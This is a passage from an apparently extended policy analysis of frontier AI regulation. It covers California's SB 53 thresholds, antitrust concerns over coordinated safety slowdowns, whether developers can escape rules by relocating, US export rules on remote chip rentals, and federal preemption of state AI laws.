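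California's legislation became weaker as opposition grew. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $139 million training run in the earlier example, those limits would be about $14 million and $42 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

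The changes to SB 53 also helped smaller developers that might compete with the biggest companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that legislators raised the revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Google's revenue was far above both figures, so the higher threshold didn't exempt it.

A high threshold matters because the cost of compliance doesn't grow in proportion to a company's size. If the fuller duties cost $5 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue, 1% for one with $500 million and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Without the exemption for smaller companies, a safety law could protect the leading developers from competition even if nobody intended it to.

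### Regulating the company instead of the model

Because few companies build frontier models, lawmakers could regulate the companies directly and worry less about which models cross a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law might cover any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI.

They give several reasons to prefer this to a limit on training compute. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and lawmakers would have to decide which of those operations count. If states decided differently, the same model could be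 covered in one and exempt in another.

The choice can make a large difference, as these invented companies show:

| Company | Annual AI research spending | Largest training run | Covered by a 10^26 threshold? | Covered by a $1 billion threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer using an efficient method | $8 billion | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Start-up making one large bet | $400 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

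Some dangers also come from a company's conduct rather than from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. A powerful model might be safe by itself but dangerous when combined with a weaker one that has more biological knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report regularly on new capabilities across all their models, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Regular reports would also make it harder for a company to avoid public attention by never officially releasing its riskiest model.

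A company could try to stay below the limit by spreading its spending across subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are near the frontier that this would be obvious.

They have no good answer for when dangerous capabilities spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. They think regulating the leading companies would still be necessary then, but not sufficient. A law could also cover companies that meet either test, which would include both companies in the table. SB 53 already partly combines the two approaches, with its compute and revenue tests.

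### When safety agreements look like a cartel

Cooperation among a few dominant firms raises concerns under competition law because together they can raise prices or slow innovation without losing many customers to rivals. In the United States, the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors that have these effects.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, as The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Part of their evidence is that leaders of the other three companies publicly supported an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the day he published it. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they will have to show that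 the public statements amounted to an agreement.

Legal experts disagree about how serious the antitrust danger is. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown when they could have emphasized shared safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition.

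A European case shows why the law shouldn't exempt everything companies call safety. Carmakers cooperated on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers could similarly agree on a common safety test and then discourage one another from going beyond it.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Officials seem reluctant to grant it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Other current and former officials say companies can already cooperate on safety legally.

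Competition law probably allows AI developers to share technical information. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share details of cyber threats without breaking the law, and AI developers could use this as a model for warning one another about a flaw. But Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing statutory safe harbours provide only partial protection.

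The minimum-participation rule encourages each company to accept limits because its rivals must accept them too, but if the companies arranged this among themselves, it would look a lot like the agreement in the lawsuit. A government could reduce this risk by writing the terms and inviting each company to sign separately. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

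### When one important developer refuses

In Dawson and Segerson's model, one firm can make up for another's refusal by cutting its own emissions further. AI developers can't do this for catastrophic risk. If five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

Suppose four of the five developers sign a pledge and somehow eliminate their risk entirely, while the fifth takes advantage of their caution to race ahead and raises its own risk to 5%. The total risk is then 5%, slightly higher than before anyone signed.

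How much a refusal matters depends on the instrument:

| Instrument | The developer that refuses | The developers that take part |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Loses some goodwill | May lose business to the one that refused |
| Subsidy or tax credit | Gives up the money | Keep the money, but may still lose the race |
| Safe harbour | Remains exposed to lawsuits | Keep their legal protection |
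| EU Code of Practice | Must show it obeys the AI Act some other way | Keep their simpler route |
| Disclosure law | Can be fined | Can expect their rival to face the same duties |

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg didn't endorse the call for a coordinated slowdown, and argued that developers already have strong reasons to fix unsafe models because customers won't buy dangerous products. Meta has roughly a million H100 equivalents, enough compute to put pressure on any rivals that slowed down without it. Customers might reward those rivals for being careful, but might also switch to whichever model works best.

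A refusal can be useful if it persuades lawmakers to act. Dawson and Segerson's scheme depends on the threat of a law, and with five developers everyone can see who made it fail. But the tax in their model is imposed automatically, whereas Congress might take years to respond, and the developer that refused would keep its advantage in the meantime.

### Which approach gains more from concentration

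For catastrophic risks, the industry's concentration strengthens the case for mandatory rules. Pledges depend on the industry being small much more than laws do. If the number of important developers rose from five to fifty, the chance that all of them kept a pledge would fall from 59% to 0.5%. A law would need more inspectors but would still bind every developer it covers. A law also avoids the antitrust problem.

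This advantage depends on the regulator having enough experts of its own to disagree with the developers. If it adopts whatever standard the leading companies propose, a mandatory rule could be as weak as a pledge and harder for a new competitor to satisfy. The regulator also needs a way to cover less wealthy companies once their models have dangerous capabilities too.

Voluntary agreements are better suited to activities where one developer's refusal does limited harm, such as sharing information about security flaws or trying out new tests. For more demanding commitments, the government would need a way to detect broken promises and a credible law ready to take effect if a major developer refused. Rewards can help when a developer's main objection is the cost of the safety work, but they help much less when it fears falling behind competitors.

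## Whether developers can avoid a rule by moving

A developer can sometimes avoid a rule by moving. Whether this works depends on which part of the company moves and on the criteria that determine whom the law covers.

### What can move

The times below are rough estimates for a large developer.

| What moves | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Minutes to hours | Some risk of theft |
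| Sales | Days to stop them | Lost revenue |
| A planned training run | Weeks, if another site has free chips | Higher rent and some delay |
| Headquarters | Months | Legal fees and taxes |
| Staff | Months to years | Higher pay, and researchers who refuse to go |
| Data centres | Years | New buildings and power connections |

Weights move fastest because they are just a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. Staff are much harder to move. A researcher in San Francisco who doesn't want to live in Texas can join a rival nearby, and California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements.

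Most of these moves don't exempt a developer from the main disclosure laws. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act both cover companies based elsewhere that offer their models in New York or Europe, so a developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept its customers in New York and Paris would still owe the same duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create federal duties, would also cover developers that operate in interstate or foreign commerce.

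A rule that depends on where training happens is much easier to avoid. Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity, for example, doesn't apply to a data centre in Ohio.

Laws based on sales also have a gap, because a company doesn't sell the models it keeps for its own staff. A developer could sell an older model in New York while training and using its newest one entirely in Texas. New York's law might not cover the newest model, which may be the company's riskiest.

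### When leaving is worthwhile

A firm that cares only about money leaves a place when

cost of obeying the rule > cost of moving + profit from lost sales

The left side should include only the costs the firm would escape by moving. If the rule still applies after the move, that side is zero and the firm has no reason to move.

Suppose a developer makes a 25% profit on $10 billion in annual sales, $600 million of which come from New York. Obeying New York's law costs it $10 million a year. To escape the law, it would have to close its operations and block its customers there, which would cost $5 million plus $150 million in lost profit. Now suppose a different state imposes a 20% tax on training compute, which comes to about $28 million on the $139 million training run from the earlier example. The developer could avoid the tax by renting chips in another state for $10 million more, including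 the cost of the delay, and wouldn't lose any customers.

| | New York's disclosure law | State tax on training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of obeying | $10 million | $28 million |
| Cost of moving | $5 million | $10 million |
| Profit from lost sales | $150 million | None |
| Cheaper choice | Stay | Move the training run |

The developer would stay even if New York's law cost fifteen times as much. Ten fines at the $3 million maximum for repeat violations wouldn't change its decision either. It would move the training run if the other state's tax exceeded about 7%. If it owned its data centre, it would tolerate a higher tax for a while, but it might build the next one elsewhere.

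The same calculation applies to each product. Suppose a new voice assistant would earn $8 million in Europe in its first six months, but launching immediately would require $12 million of rushed legal work. The developer would do better to delay the launch, even though leaving Europe altogether would make no sense.

A small company with few customers in New York would have more reason to leave, but the law's revenue threshold exempts most such companies.

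### What polluting industries did

Economists have long asked whether strict environmental rules push factories elsewhere. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) compared American counties that faced stricter rules because they had failed federal air quality standards with counties that had met the standards. Over 15 years, the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. The country as a whole lost fewer, because a job that moves from a failing county to a cleaner one widens the gap by two but leaves the national total unchanged.

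Trade between countries shows less movement. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) suggests that pollution control is a small part of most industries' costs, and that the industries that spend the most on it are often the hardest to move. A steelworks, for example, is hard to move because it needs its furnaces, port and suppliers.

Training runs are easier to move than steelworks, since developers rent much of their compute and can send trained models anywhere. Factories mostly moved to escape rules tied to their location, and they could still sell to their old customers. The pollution evidence therefore suggests that developers could move to avoid state taxes and limits on training, but it provides little evidence about disclosure laws that apply based on where a company sells. A shortage of sites with enough electricity would slow relocation, at least for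 a few years.

### The Brussels effect

Companies may also apply a strict rule in places that don't require it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the home of the EU's main institutions. A company that wants European customers must obey European rules, and if making two versions of a product costs too much, it sells the European version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that this is likely for parts of the EU's AI rules.

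The effect should be strongest for work that developers do once per model. If the AI Act leads a company to test whether a model can help someone with biological weapons, Americans benefit from the same tests, because training a separate model for every country would be too expensive. The effect should be weaker for features that software can switch on by location, such as an age check. It may be weakest for disclosure, since a developer can send a report to the European AI Office without showing it to anyone in California.

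### Threats to leave

AI companies have talked about leaving a jurisdiction more often than they have done so. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice. The threat may still have helped OpenAI, because lawmakers were negotiating the Act at the time.

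In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the later SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that this made no sense, because the bill wasn't limited to companies with headquarters in California. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody knows what OpenAI would have done, but the company was still in San Francisco when SB 53 took effect.

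Withholding a product is more common. In 2024 Meta kept some of its Llama models that can interpret images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but kept offering text models and its social networks there. This fits the calculation above, since Meta gave up relatively little by withholding a free model. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. OpenAI restored the service within about a month, after adding privacy information and an age check.

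At a panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw from the most difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was mainly concerned about smaller businesses and did not announce that any frontier developer would leave.

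Lawmakers can check a company's threat to leave by asking which sales it would give up. The threat is more credible when it concerns a training site or a minor product than when it concerns a large market. Leaving a large market would also be very public, and customers elsewhere might wonder why the company was so unwilling to publish its safety tests.

### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies provide the clearest example of compute moving to avoid a rule. After the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries. The import figures don't show how many of the chips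 were used for such rentals, as some may have served local customers or ended up with smugglers.

The Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule that restricts these rentals. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide a large amount of compute to a company based in China or another restricted country. It also needs a licence if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

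The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A company that wanted 20,000 chips without crossing the threshold would have to rent from at least 27 separate data centres. Connecting them for a single training run would cross the threshold, because the rule adds up the compute at linked sites.

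The rule is hard to avoid by moving because it depends on the customer's headquarters and parent company, not the chip's location. It also covers customers that train models on behalf of restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre won't identify its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. Chips already installed abroad may need new authorization if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence.

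A Chinese founder might avoid the rule by starting a new company in Singapore with no Chinese parent, though moving an established company would be much harder. Two other weaknesses are that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media, and that a customer could lie about what its chips are doing.

A court might also reject it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The department now claims that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice.

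The rule was written to restrict China's access to compute and doesn't require anyone to publish a safety test. But it shows how a government could stop its own developers from escaping a safety law by training abroad. The law could cover any developer whose headquarters or parent company is in the country. The rule already produces some information about American companies, because it requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and exempts US-based recipients only if they report every month.

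### Paying developers to come

Incentives rarely drive a company away, because it can turn down a subsidy if it dislikes the conditions. But companies can look elsewhere for a better subsidy, and states that compete for data centres make this easy.

Suppose one state offers a developer a $50 million tax break if it publishes detailed safety reports, and publishing them would cost the developer $10 million. A neighbouring state offers $45 million without conditions. The first offer is worth only $40 million after costs, so the developer builds in the second state. To attract the developer, the first state must raise its offer above $55 million or drop the condition. If it drops the condition, it pays for the building's location but gets no safety information about the developer's models.

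A state may be paying companies that would have come anyway. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, concludes that typical incentives change between 2% and 25% of the location decisions they reward. A state that gives every new data centre $50 million would therefore pay between $200 million (at 25%) and $2.5 billion (at 2%) for each one that wouldn't have come otherwise.

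A condition on a federal tax break would avoid competition between states, because developers couldn't escape it by moving to another state. A state could also attach its condition to something developers can't easily get in neighbouring states, such as a quick connection to a large power grid. Local opposition to data centres gives states some bargaining power because it leaves developers with fewer places to build.

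### Changing the regulator without moving

A company can also stay where it is and get a different government to set the rules. When federal law preempts state law, a developer can avoid the state's rules without relocating or losing customers.

A lawsuit can have a similar effect. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. In May, Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law. It had already postponed the Act once, so its legislators may have wanted changes anyway.

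The Justice Department became involved because of Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told the department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws also lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies must consider similar conditions on other grants. These funding conditions make the order an incentive-based instrument aimed at states instead of companies.

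An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued, but White House pressure can stop a bill from becoming law. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that a proposed frontier AI law was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting senator in a primary four months later, so defying the White House doesn't seem to have hurt him much.

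The order also directed officials not to recommend preempting state laws on compute and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. States can therefore expect to keep their data-centre subsidies and bans.

### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

Congress can preempt state laws but has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called their draft the best federal safety framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad.

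Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

Developers who exchanged state rules for the federal FRONTIER Act would face stricter requirements in some respects. Unlike California's law, the Act would count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The biggest developers would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The Act defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This addresses the complaint that companies write their own rules, though the definition leaves the assessor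 a great deal of discretion.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline that would turn the Act into a federal minimum, or "floor". It would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November, Lau and colleagues report. Under a floor, developers would have little chance to escape a strict state, because its law would still apply to them.

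Anthropic wants something closer to the original version. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which would require safety plans, public reports and outside evaluation but override state rules on the same subjects. Under the draft, only a federal judge could halt a dangerous model, at the Commerce Department's request, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days without going to court first.

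In June Anthropic had written that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law" (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The company can say that its draft is such a law. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Bullock also thinks the draft is weaker, though he called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers have done.

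Anthropic had a particular reason to want a judge involved, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June. The company was helping to design a limit on a power that had recently cost it money, though that doesn't make judicial review a bad idea.

### One standard or many

The industry's main argument for a national standard is that states can impose conflicting duties. Schruers gives the example of laws that require companies to verify people's ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it. States may also define the same AI product differently. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

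CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the few that govern frontier safety.

Those laws are similar enough that complying with all of them needn't cost much more than complying with one. If the first costs a developer $5 million a year and each similar law adds $1 million, the three state laws cost $7 million a year. Fifty would cost $54 million, or more if they conflicted. The case for one standard will get stronger if many more states pass their own laws.

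States reply that they acted because Congress didn't, and that their experiments show Congress what works. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year override. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December panel. Butler would accept a common national standard if Congress based it on the strongest state protections. Under a floor, courts would still have to make some difficult comparisons, such as whether a law with faster incident reports is "more protective" than one with better audits.

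Preemption also changes how much campaigners can threaten a company. Suppose ten states each have an independent 10% chance of passing a safety law that would cost a developer $100 million. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so the developer would spend up to $65 million on voluntary measures that reliably prevented all ten. If a federal ceiling left only Congress able to pass such a law, also with a 10% chance, the limit would fall to $10 million. The developer would have less reason to respond to the same public pressure, and campaigners who lost in Washington could not turn to the states. A federal floor would leave the threat of state laws in place.
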